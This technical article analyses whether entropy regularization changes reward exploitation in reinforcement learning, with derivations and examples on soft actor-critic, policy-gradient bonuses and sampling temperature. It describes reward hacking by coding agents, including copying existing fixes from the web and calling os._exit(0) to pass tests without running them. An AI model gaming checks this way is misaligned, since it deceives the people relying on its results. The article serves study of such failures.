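# Does entropy regularization reduce the exploitation of misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning?

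## What are entropy regularization and reward exploitation, and why might one affect the other?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Entropy regularization is a common addition that gives the system a bonus for keeping its choices random. Engineers mostly use it to keep the system trying alternatives, so that it does not settle too early on one habit. Some researchers also see a possible safety benefit. The score almost never captures exactly what the designers want, and a system that maximizes it less fully might do less damage where the score is wrong. It is also plausible that a system which keeps experimenting will find more ways to score well without doing what the designers want.

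### Policies, proxy rewards and exploits

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A robot's actions are movements, and a language model's action is to choose the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the score that would capture what the designers want. Designers can rarely write down the true reward, so researchers who study how the two rewards differ build settings in which they know both.

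Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a household robot with three rooms to clean. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but suppose the proxy pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the bedroom or kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the other two rooms earns 0 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when two policies π and π′ exist that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

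J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Not every omission has this effect. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom and only leaves out the kitchen, no such pair exists among policies that either clean a room or skip it. Randomness brings the problem back. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 by the proxy and 1.9 in truth, while a robot that cleans just the bedroom earns 1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved the general version: over all policies that may randomize, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. So almost any proxy is hackable in this strict sense, though the theorem says only that a bad trade exists somewhere, not that training will find it.

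A misspecified reward is a proxy that differs from the true reward in ways that can change which behaviour scores best. An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward and low true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns or uses exploits.

Coding agents, language models that edit software on their own, provide recent examples of reward exploitation. Their proxy reward is usually whether the edited code passes a test suite. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post from the coding company Cursor, Jain used an automated auditor to review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that human programmers had already fixed. The auditor found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the existing fix rather than deriving one. Most often, it found the accepted change on the public web and copied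 it nearly word for word.

Jain's case comes from testing, but training uses much the same format. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual training environment as a copy of a repository, a description of the bug and a hidden set of tests, and argues that models learn to search for the answer in environments that accidentally contain it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) centres on a far cruder, one-line exploit. A call to os._exit(0) at the start of a solution ends the program with a success code before any test has run.

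### Entropy and the entropy bonus

Shannon entropy measures how random a policy's choice is. For a policy π that chooses among n actions it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

with the sum running over the actions. Take four actions. A policy that gives each of them 25% has entropy log 4, about 1.386 with natural logarithms, which is the maximum for four actions. A policy that gives one action 97% and the other three 1% each has entropy

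−0.97 log 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log 0.01 ≈ 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168.

Raising e to the power of each entropy gives an effective number of actions, which is 4 for the uniform policy and about 1.18 for the concentrated one.

Entropy regularization changes what training maximizes, from expected reward alone to

expected reward + α × H(π).

The coefficient α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. Suppose one of the four actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. The concentrated policy, which takes the rewarded action 97% of the time, then scores 0.97 + 0.168α, and the uniform policy scores 0.25 + 1.386α. The concentrated policy scores higher only when α is below about 0.59. The best policy for any given α is the Boltzmann policy, which lies between the extremes.

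The entropy H depends only on the policy's probabilities, so a policy that puts 97% on an honest repair receives the same entropy bonus as one that puts 97% on `os._exit(0)`, provided both distribute the remaining 3% in the same way.

### An entropy bonus is a penalty for leaving the uniform policy

The same bonus has a second description, which makes it easier to compare with the other main tool for restraining a policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy:

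KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on actions that are rare under the reference. Now let the reference be the uniform policy, which gives every action probability 1/n. Dividing by 1/n is multiplying by n, so

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + Σ π(a) log n = log n − H(π).

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. For the concentrated four-action policy the divergence is 1.386 − 0.168, or about 1.218. A penalty of β times this divergence gives the objective

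expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ uniform) = expected reward + β × H(π) − β log n.

The term β log n is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. An entropy bonus with coefficient α is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with β = α and a uniform reference. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses the KL term in its objective because it is more general, and recovers the ordinary entropy bonus by making the reference uniform. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) states the same relation for soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control. In a task with many steps, the constant enters once per step, so it cancels only if every policy faces the same number of steps. If a policy can end the episode early, an entropy bonus favours long episodes because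 it is never negative, while a KL penalty favours short ones because it never adds to the score.

One reason to choose a uniform reference is convenience. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it needs no extra training or memory. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) accepts the usual motives for an entropy bonus but finds the uniform reference harder to justify when the number of actions is large. Language models are an extreme case, because a uniform policy over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens writes random strings. For these models, developers normally use a KL penalty with the starting model as the reference, and that model already writes sensible text.

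*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that when the reference policy gives two outputs equal probability, the best regularized policy favours the one with the higher proxy reward. An entropy bonus is equivalent to using a uniform reference, so this holds for every pair of actions. If an exploit has a higher proxy reward than the intended behaviour, the entropy bonus narrows the gap in probability between them but cannot reverse it, whereas a reference policy that rarely produces the exploit can.

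### Three ways entropy could matter

If the entropy bonus contains no information about which behaviours are exploits, any effect on exploitation must be indirect. Three hypotheses about this effect make different predictions.

The optimistic argument is that entropy regularization acts as a hedge, since a policy that spreads its probability loses less when one of its favoured actions turns out to be worthless. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) gives a version of this argument, in which an entropy term keeps some probability on every action and so makes the policy robust to errors and noise in the learned value estimates. This does not necessarily extend to misspecified rewards. Noise is as likely to understate an action's value as to overstate it, whereas an exploit is by definition an action that the proxy overrates, and training pushes the policy towards such actions. *Your Policy Regularizer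 is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) belongs to a separate body of theory that connects regularized policies with robustness to an opponent who alters the rewards.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) offers some support from language models. The experiment took three checkpoints trained on preference data with different degrees of conservatism, trained each one further against a learned reward, and tracked its actual accuracy on school mathematics problems. According to the paper, strong conservatism lowers entropy, low-entropy policies write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the policy then exploits the reward model's uncertainty about those answers. The theoretical argument looks shaky, because the proof that entropy falls as the conservatism parameter rises relies on a fact about Gibbs distributions that implies the opposite under the paper's own choice of temperature.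 The experiment also varied conservatism rather than entropy itself, so some other property of the conservative checkpoints could explain the result.

A more deflationary view is that entropy regularization only weakens optimization. A policy trained with a large α pursues all reward less strongly, whether the reward comes from exploits or from the intended behavior. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) builds this view into its definitions by measuring optimization pressure as e^(−α), which falls as entropy regularization increases. An entropy bonus can still help on this view. Training on an imperfect proxy often raises the true reward for a while and then lowers it, which is called overoptimization, and a policy under less pressure may stop near the peak. But ending training earlier should then work about as well, because the randomness itself would contribute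 nothing.

The third possibility is that entropy helps the agent discover exploits. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy has tried. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes early reward hacking as simple algorithms finding high-scoring behaviours more or less by accident, which training then reinforced. Two more recent experiments suggest that finding the exploit is often the hard part. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploits in text games, models often played several games before finding one, but after a first hack they almost always hacked again. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to make models learn coding exploits through reinforcement learning. The models learned them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Neither experiment varied entropy, and trying new strategies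 across several games involves more than picking tokens more randomly. Still, if exploitation is limited by how rarely models find exploits, an entropy bonus could increase it by keeping the policy exploring.

These hypotheses can all be true of a single training run. Extra randomness might help the policy find an exploit faster early in training, but then keep it from using that exploit every time.

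### How to tell whether exploitation has fallen

The most direct measure of reward exploitation is the exploit rate, the share of attempts in which the policy uses an exploit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the safety company Gray Swan ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.8, which retrieved most of its successful fixes in Jain's audit, made no clear attempt to retrieve one on any of Gui's 20 tasks, where the agent could only read files and had no network. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but given Jain's figures for the same model, the difference in environment seems at least as likely an explanation.

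A worse problem with entropy is that it can lower the exploit rate just by making the policy more random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible patches for a bug, of which one repairs it, one calls `os._exit(0)` and 998 do nothing useful. A trained policy submits the repair 70% of the time and the exploit 30% of the time. Raising α until the policy is uniform cuts the exploit rate from 30% to 0.1%, but it also cuts the repair rate from 70% to 0.1%. A random policy rarely exploits anything because it rarely does anything that takes precision. The same flaw affects measures based on the gap between proxy and true reward, such as the difference EleutherAI tracked between the scores of an insecure and a secure checker. In this example, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.001.

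*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) considers a related method, which penalizes a policy for straying from a known safe one. A large enough penalty just reproduces the safe policy, so the method is useful only if some penalty weight λ blocks the hack and still permits real improvement. Let J be a policy's observed reward and D its distance from the safe policy. The improved policy scores higher than the safe one after the penalty only if λ < (J_improved − J_safe) / D_improved. If the hacking policy is further from the safe policy than the improved one is, the improved policy scores higher than the hacking one only if λ > (J_hacking − J_improved) / (D_hacking − D_improved). In many of the small grid environments that the paper examined, no λ met both conditions.

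True reward measures what designers ultimately care about, and a useless random policy scores poorly on it. True reward can also remain high when the exploit rate is high. When Jain sealed the repository history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a much smaller loss than one would expect from the 63% retrieval figure, so the agent could evidently repair many of the bugs it had been looking up. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. That gives a clear threshold, but a policy that α has made too random to drive properly would count as reward hacking even if it used no exploits.

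True reward alone cannot show why a policy improved. Finding the reason requires comparing the true reward of policies trained with and without the entropy bonus at points where both earn the same proxy reward. Their true rewards should match if entropy only weakens optimization, but the policy trained with the bonus should have the higher true reward if entropy hedges against errors in the proxy.

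*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that such a comparison can reveal a difference that theory misses. It studied a method that periodically resets the reference policy during training. In theory, k resets should lead to the same final policy as one run with the KL penalty divided by k. The two approaches reached roughly similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The comparison requires the two runs to overlap in proxy reward, and a heavily regularized policy may never reach the proxy rewards at which serious exploitation begins. Experiments that report only the final true reward, with and without an entropy bonus, cannot separate hedging from weaker optimization, because either would improve the true reward whenever the run without the bonus has gone on too long.

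## How do soft actor-critic, entropy bonuses and sampling temperature change a policy?

"Entropy regularization" covers procedures that affect a policy differently, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. Soft actor-critic counts randomness as part of the reward over a whole episode. The entropy bonus in many game-playing agents and language-model trainers counts it only at the step where the choice occurs. Sampling temperature makes choices more or less random without changing the objective.

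### Soft actor-critic counts randomness as future reward

Maximum-entropy RL chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ_t E[ r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

where s_t is the situation, or state, at step t and a_t is the action. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, turned this objective into a practical algorithm for continuous movements. It trains an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, a network that estimates how much reward and entropy will follow from an action. The critic's estimate is the soft Q-value, and it should satisfy

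Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy, so V(s) is the expected Q-value plus α times the entropy of the choice at s. Computing the right-hand side from the current estimates and using it as the new Q is the soft Bellman backup. The ordinary backup is the same without the α term.

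That term can make an agent prefer a smaller reward if it can act more randomly while earning it. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Behind the left door is one lever that gives a reward of 1, and behind the right door are four levers that each give 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the left door has a soft Q-value of 1, because a single lever leaves nothing to randomize. The right door has a soft Q-value of 0.5 + α log 4, or 0.5 + 1.386α, so the agent prefers it whenever α is above about 0.36. Haarnoja and colleagues intend this effect. They say that including entropy in the value function encourages exploration by raising the value of regions that lead to high-entropy behaviour.

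The actor moves towards the Boltzmann policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). At α = 0.5, the agent in the example takes the right door about 60% of the time. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating full policy evaluation with full policy improvement converges to the best policy in the permitted class when the number of actions is finite. The practical algorithm uses neural networks and takes small steps, so it only approximates that procedure.

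Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, simplified the method later the same year. Their training loop has four steps:

1. The actor samples an action, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a memory that holds up to a million such records.
2. The program draws 256 records. For each one it samples a fresh action a′ from the current actor at s′ and computes the target y = r + γ[Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]. Here Q̄ is the lower of two estimates from slow-moving copies of two critics. Each critic then takes a gradient step to reduce ½(Q(s, a) − y)².
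3. The actor takes a gradient step to reduce the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a), again with the lower of the two critics. The first term penalizes concentrated policies, and the second penalizes actions that the critics rate poorly.
4. The program adjusts α.

Taking the lower of two critics' value estimates protects only against actions that a critic overrates relative to the proxy reward. Both critics learn from the same stored rewards, so if the proxy rewards an exploit, both will learn to assign it a high value.

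### Automatic tuning fixes the average entropy and lets α move

The effect of a given α depends on the scale of a task's rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the best policy in the same way as dividing α by 10. In the first soft actor-critic paper's experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the policy stayed nearly uniform when rewards were small and couldn't use the reward signal. When rewards were large, the policy learned quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and settled at a poor local optimum.

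The revised algorithm therefore has the designer choose a minimum average entropy H̄ and finds the α that achieves it. The fourth step of the loop reduces

J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − αH̄ ] = α (H(π) − H̄)

The slope in α is H(π) − H̄, so α rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. The target can be negative because entropy for continuous actions uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. A uniform choice over an interval of width 1/e, or about 0.37, has an entropy of −1. Actions run from −1 to 1, so the target amounts to spreading each joint's command over roughly a fifth of its range. Because the entropy term is negative at the target, the "bonus" lowers the score at every step, whereas with discrete actions it can only add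 to the score.

The entropy target applies to the average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy in every state because they wanted the policy to explore where the best action is uncertain and to act more deterministically where one action is clearly better. But in a state where an exploit yields far more reward than any other action, the exploit is the clearly better action by the critic's estimates. The policy can take it there almost every time and still meet the target by acting more randomly in other states.

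The same paper is also a source for the claim that entropy makes policies robust. A small four-legged robot, Minitaur, trained on flat ground for about two hours and then walked on slopes, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. The paper credits entropy maximization during training but reports no robot run without it for comparison. The test also changed the terrain but not the reward.

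### A3C and PPO reward randomness one step at a time

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, a method of this kind that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. With its entropy coefficient written as α, each update follows

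∇log π(a_t|s_t) × (R_t − V(s_t)) + α ∇H(π(·|s_t))

where R_t is the total reward from step t onwards and V(s_t) is the expected total. The difference R_t − V(s_t) is an estimate of the action's advantage. Mnih and colleagues found that the entropy term improved exploration, and they used α = 0.01 on Atari games and 0.0001 for simulated robots.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, included the same entropy bonus as an option in PPO. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of updates. The bonus is separate from this mechanism, and the paper's comparison on seven simulated robotics tasks left it out. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still says the bonus can encourage exploration.

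In these updates, R_t contains rewards but no entropy. The bonus flattens the distribution at the current state but does not credit an action for leading to states where the policy can be random. In the example with the doors, the agent compares payoffs of 1 and 0.5 whatever lies behind them. With α = 0.5 in both cases, it takes the right door 27% of the time with the bonus and 60% of the time under soft actor-critic, so the two methods prefer different doors.

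In their paper on soft Q-learning, Schulman and colleagues call the one-step entropy bonus "naive" and the version with entropy in the returns "proper". They compared the two on Atari games, using a coefficient of 0.01 and settings tuned for the naive version. The proper version performed the same or possibly better. Game scores were both the training reward and the measure of success, so the comparison doesn't show which version exploits a wrong reward less.

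In another experiment in the same paper, Schulman and colleagues tested two modified versions of a Q-learning agent, one with an entropy bonus and one with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The bonus version did slightly better than the unmodified agent, and the penalty version did worse. They suggest that the benefit may have come from the constant that separates the bonus from the penalty, which favours longer games. Although there were only two runs per game, the experiment shows why an improvement after adding entropy to the returns is weak evidence that randomness was responsible.

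### Two forms of the bonus for language models

A language model generates a response y to a prompt x one token at a time and usually receives a reward only at the end. Developers can add an entropy term to either the loss or the reward.

An entropy bonus can be added as a term in the loss, as in A3C and PPO. The trainer samples responses, computes the usual policy objective, and adds α times the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at the positions in those responses. Shen (2025) writes the training objective in this form in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*.

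The reward-term form changes the score of each response to

r(x, y) − α log π(y|x)

so a response earns more if the model was unlikely to write it. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, use the same construction for general agents and describe the extra term as an exploration bonus for rare actions. Averaged over the model's own responses, −log π(y|x) is the entropy of the whole response, so this form optimizes the maximum-entropy objective.

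The two forms look interchangeable, because the entropy of a response is the sum of the expected entropies at its positions. Their gradients are different. Write H_t for the next-token entropy at position t. The gradient of the whole-response entropy has two parts at each position:

∇H_t + ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t) × (H_{t+1} + H_{t+2} + … )

where y_<t is the text before position t. The first part flattens the distribution at that position. The second makes a token more likely if it leads to text where the model will have many options. A loss term normally supplies only the first part, because the trainer measures entropy on text that it has already sampled and treats that text as fixed. Shen's objective, for example, evaluates entropy along responses written by an earlier copy of the model.

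The second part can favour an exploit such as calling `os._exit(0)`. Any valid code can follow the call, since none of it will run, while a genuine repair constrains nearly every token. If the model writes another 50 tokens after the call and has ten equally acceptable options for each, those tokens add 50 × log 10, or about 115, to the entropy of the response. At α = 0.001, the exploit gains about 0.115 on top of a reward of 1 for passing the tests. The loss-term form would also flatten the distribution over those 50 tokens, but their entropy would not make the call itself more likely.

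Many trainers rescale rewards, which can change the effect of an entropy term included in the reward. GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*). If every response in a group is correct, the plain rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. With −α log π(y|x) included, the rewards differ only in that term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. The update then favours the less likely responses in the group just as strongly however small α is. A trainer can avoid this by adding the entropy term after the division.

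### Entropy per token and entropy per response

Papers on language models report entropy either per response or per token. Shen's definition sums −log π over the tokens of a response, while Hao and colleagues average the next-token entropy over the tokens in the sampled responses.

Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to nine tokens of a ten-token answer and splits the probability evenly among four options for the other. There are four equally likely answers, so the entropy of the response is log 4, or 1.386, and the average per token is 0.139. If the model writes twice as much text in the same way, the response entropy doubles to 2.773 and the average stays at 0.139. A bonus on total entropy therefore rewards longer responses, unlike a bonus on the average.

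The effect of a coefficient also depends on the number of actions and steps. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a one-step bonus with α = 0.01 is at most 0.01 × log 18, or about 0.03. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum per token is 0.01 × 11.5, or 0.115. Over a 1,000-token response the sum could reach 115, while the reward for a correct answer is perhaps 1. No useful model comes near that maximum, but a coefficient that works in games may not work for text. Shen argues that when nearly all tokens are wrong, pulling the policy towards uniform causes large bias and weak gains. His alternative measures entropy only among the model's most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. It also raises the coefficient when this entropy falls below a chosen band and lowers it when the entropy is above the band, much as soft actor-critic tunes α.

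Neither entropy per token nor entropy per response measures how varied a model's strategies are. A model that opens every program with `os._exit(0)` and fills the rest with varied code can have high entropy by both measures while it exploits the tests every time. A model that sometimes writes an honest repair and sometimes an exploit may have low entropy, because only one token is uncertain and the rest of the program is nearly certain once that token is chosen.

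Entropy also changes during training without an entropy bonus. Hao and colleagues derived an approximation in which reinforcing a token lowers the entropy H at its position if the token's probability is above e^(−H), and raises it if the probability is below that. This threshold is 1 divided by the effective number of options. Penalizing a token has the opposite effects. Entropy collapse, a rapid fall in policy entropy, occurs when updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. Models mostly sample tokens they already favour, so training only on correct answers quickly causes collapse, as Hao and colleagues observed.

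By the same approximation, reinforcing an exploit raises entropy while the exploit is rare and lowers it once the exploit is common. High or rising entropy in a training log is therefore not evidence that the model is avoiding exploits.

### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Sampling temperature T divides the scores first:

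π_T(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring token, and higher temperatures move the distribution towards uniform. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
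| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

Changing the temperature T never changes the order of the tokens by probability. If the top token begins an honest repair and the second begins an exploit, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the exploit's probability from 24.5% to 30.7%. If the exploit has the top score instead, the same change reduces its probability from 66.5% to 50.6%. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a higher temperature makes exploits more likely, and the measured effects depend on the model and the task.

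Changing T after training doesn't affect the model's weights or scores, so setting T back to 1 restores the original behaviour exactly. Changing T while collecting training data has lasting effects, because it changes which responses the trainer evaluates and reinforces. Suppose a model faces a two-way choice and takes the exploit 0.1% of the time. At T = 1.5, that becomes about 1%, and the chance of at least one exploit in a group of 16 responses rises from 1.6% to about 15%. Once an exploit appears and earns a high reward, training raises its score, and it stays more likely even if the developer later runs the model at a low temperature. The higher temperature increases exploration here even though the objective has no entropy term.

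A Boltzmann policy with scores Q/α, sampled at temperature T, gives probabilities proportional to exp(Q/(αT)). In a one-step problem with fixed rewards, doubling T therefore has the same effect as doubling α. In a problem with several steps, the effects differ because α also affects the Q-values.

In the two-door example, soft actor-critic with α = 0.5 takes the right door 60% of the time. Sampling from that policy at T = 2 lowers this to 55%, closer to even odds. Retraining with α = 1 raises it to 71%, because a larger α gives more weight to having several options behind the right door. Temperature can produce the same change only if it applies to whole paths. Raising each path's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling also gives 71%, because four of the five paths go through the right door. Language models apply temperature to each token separately, so even a high temperature does not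 create the preference for states with more options that a larger α does.

Robot experiments usually also change the policy when it is used. Soft actor-critic trains a random policy, but for evaluation Haarnoja and colleagues replaced each sampled action with the mean of the actor's distribution, which generally gave a higher return. This resembles setting T close to zero. It removes the randomness from each action but keeps α's effect on which states the policy learned to seek. If entropy reduces exploitation by spreading probability over several actions, evaluating at the mean action discards that benefit, and any benefit that remains must come from what the policy learned during training.

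## What happens to an exploit under a Boltzmann policy?

Training with an entropy bonus pushes a policy towards the Boltzmann policy, whose formula shows how much probability an exploit keeps. That probability depends on the exploit's proxy reward and the number of ways to carry it out. When there are many possible actions, the useless ones can matter more than either. The calculations below describe the end point of training against a fixed proxy reward. Real runs stop before reaching it, and language models start far from the uniform policy.

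### Deriving the policy

Take a single choice among a finite set of actions, where action a has proxy reward r(a) and the policy gives it probability P(a). The objective is

Σ P(a) r(a) − α Σ P(a) log P(a), subject to Σ P(a) = 1.

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term μ(Σ P(a) − 1) for the constraint and sets the slope in each P(a) to zero:

r(a) − α (log P(a) + 1) + μ = 0.

Solving for log P(a) gives r(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action, so

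P(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/α)

and the sum in Z runs over all the actions b. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the KL-penalized version in the same way. There the exponential multiplies the reference policy's probability, and a uniform reference gives back the formula above.

A zero slope doesn't prove that this is the best policy, but rewriting the objective does. Call the Boltzmann policy P*. Its formula implies r(a) = α log P*(a) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

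α log Z − α KL(P ‖ P*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the KL version this way. Dymetman (2026) derives it from a more general identity in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and notes that researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model tuning found the same formula largely independently.

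*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the limit as α approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring action, provided no other action ties with it. If that action is an exploit, a policy trained to convergence without entropy regularization uses it every time.

### The odds of exploiting

Suppose there are N_E exploits, each with proxy reward r_E, and N_G intended actions, each with proxy reward r_G. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing cancels Z:

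P(exploit) / P(intended) = (N_E / N_G) × exp((r_E − r_G)/α).

The table shows results for a set of 1,000 actions, consisting of one exploit that scores 1.5, ten intended actions that score 1 and 989 useless actions that score 0. It also shows the effect of adding 49 more exploits that score 1.5.

| α | Exploits in the set | Exploit share | Intended share | Useless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.03% |
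| 0.2 | 1 | 42.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9% | 6.8% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 97.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 48.6% | 3.6% | 47.8% |

With one exploit, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.5 lowers the exploit rate at both steps, but only the first step improves performance on the intended task. The first step takes 51 percentage points of probability from the exploit, and 28 of them go to the intended actions. The second takes another 40 points from the exploit and 28 from the intended actions, and all 68 go to useless actions.

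The rewritten objective also shows how much the exploit adds to the maximum. A policy that never uses the exploit but otherwise keeps the Boltzmann proportions falls short of the maximum by −α log(1 − p), where p is the exploit's share under the Boltzmann policy. The shortfall is 0.5 with no entropy term, 0.28 at α = 0.1, 0.11 at α = 0.2 and 0.009 at α = 0.5. The smaller shortfall is an advantage of the entropy bonus, because training that only roughly maximizes the objective is more likely to miss an exploit that adds little to it.

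### Counts set a floor under the odds

If the exploit scores higher than the intended actions, raising α always lowers the odds of picking an exploit over an intended action, but never below N_E/N_G, the ratio of exploits to intended actions. With one exploit and ten intended actions, this minimum is 0.1. With 50 exploits and ten intended actions, it is 5, so even a completely random policy picks exploits five times as often as intended actions. In the 50-exploit case, the odds at α = 0.5 are 13.6.

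If the exploits score lower than the intended actions, entropy regularization increases exploitation instead of reducing it. Suppose 50 shortcuts each score 0.8, perhaps because they pass most of the tests, while ten intended solutions each score 1. The odds of taking a shortcut are then 5 × exp(−0.2/α), which is 0.09 at α = 0.05, 0.68 at α = 0.1 and 1.84 at α = 0.2. A policy that maximized the proxy reward alone would never take a shortcut. The entropy bonus creates the exploitation here because the shortcuts outnumber the intended solutions.

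An exploit that passes the tests may also score the same as an honest repair, because many automatically checked rewards are pass or fail. The exponential is then 1, and the odds are N_E/N_G for every α, so the size of the entropy bonus changes how often the policy fails but not how its passes divide between repairs and exploits.

The counts depend on what counts as a separate action. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) discusses this as a flaw in using the Boltzmann formula to model people. If a person likes a left route and a right route equally, the formula gives each 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right route cuts the left route to 25%. In the paper's study of 80 people, 47.5% chose the left route when there was one good route on each side. With two more routes on the right, the formula predicted that 23% would choose left, but 41% did. People evidently treated the similar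 routes more or less as one option. A Boltzmann policy treats each variant as a separate action, so an exploit that works with any variable names and any comments counts as many exploits.

Bobu and colleagues fix their model by dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options exist. Doing the same to a policy would not reliably reduce exploitation. If all the exploits counted as one option and all the intended actions as another, the odds of an exploit at α = 0.2 would be exp(2.5), or about 12. That is lower than the 61 in the case with 50 exploits, but much higher than the 1.2 in the case with one, where the greater number of intended actions reduced the odds.

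### Probability can go to noise instead

Intended actions become more common than exploits once

α > (r_E − r_G) / log(N_G/N_E)

provided there are more of them. They remain more common than N_0 useless actions that score 0 only while

α < r_G / log(N_0/N_G).

In the example with one exploit, these limits are 0.2171 and 0.2177. Around α = 0.217, the exploit, the intended actions and the useless actions each have about a third of the probability. The exploit is most likely at lower values of α, and useless actions are most likely at higher values. With 50 exploits, the intended actions are not the most likely group at any value of α.

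For text, the limits are likely to be even less favourable. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Suppose 10^100 of them are good answers that score 1, roughly ten acceptable choices per token, and nearly all the rest score 0. Under the optimal policy, the good answers are together more probable than the zero-scoring responses only when α is below about 0.0011. But a single exploit that scores 1.5 is more probable than all the good answers combined unless α is above about 0.0022, so no α would make good answers the most common. Practical training avoids the problem partly because it starts from a model that already assigns almost no probability to gibberish, and stops long before the entropy bonus has undone that.

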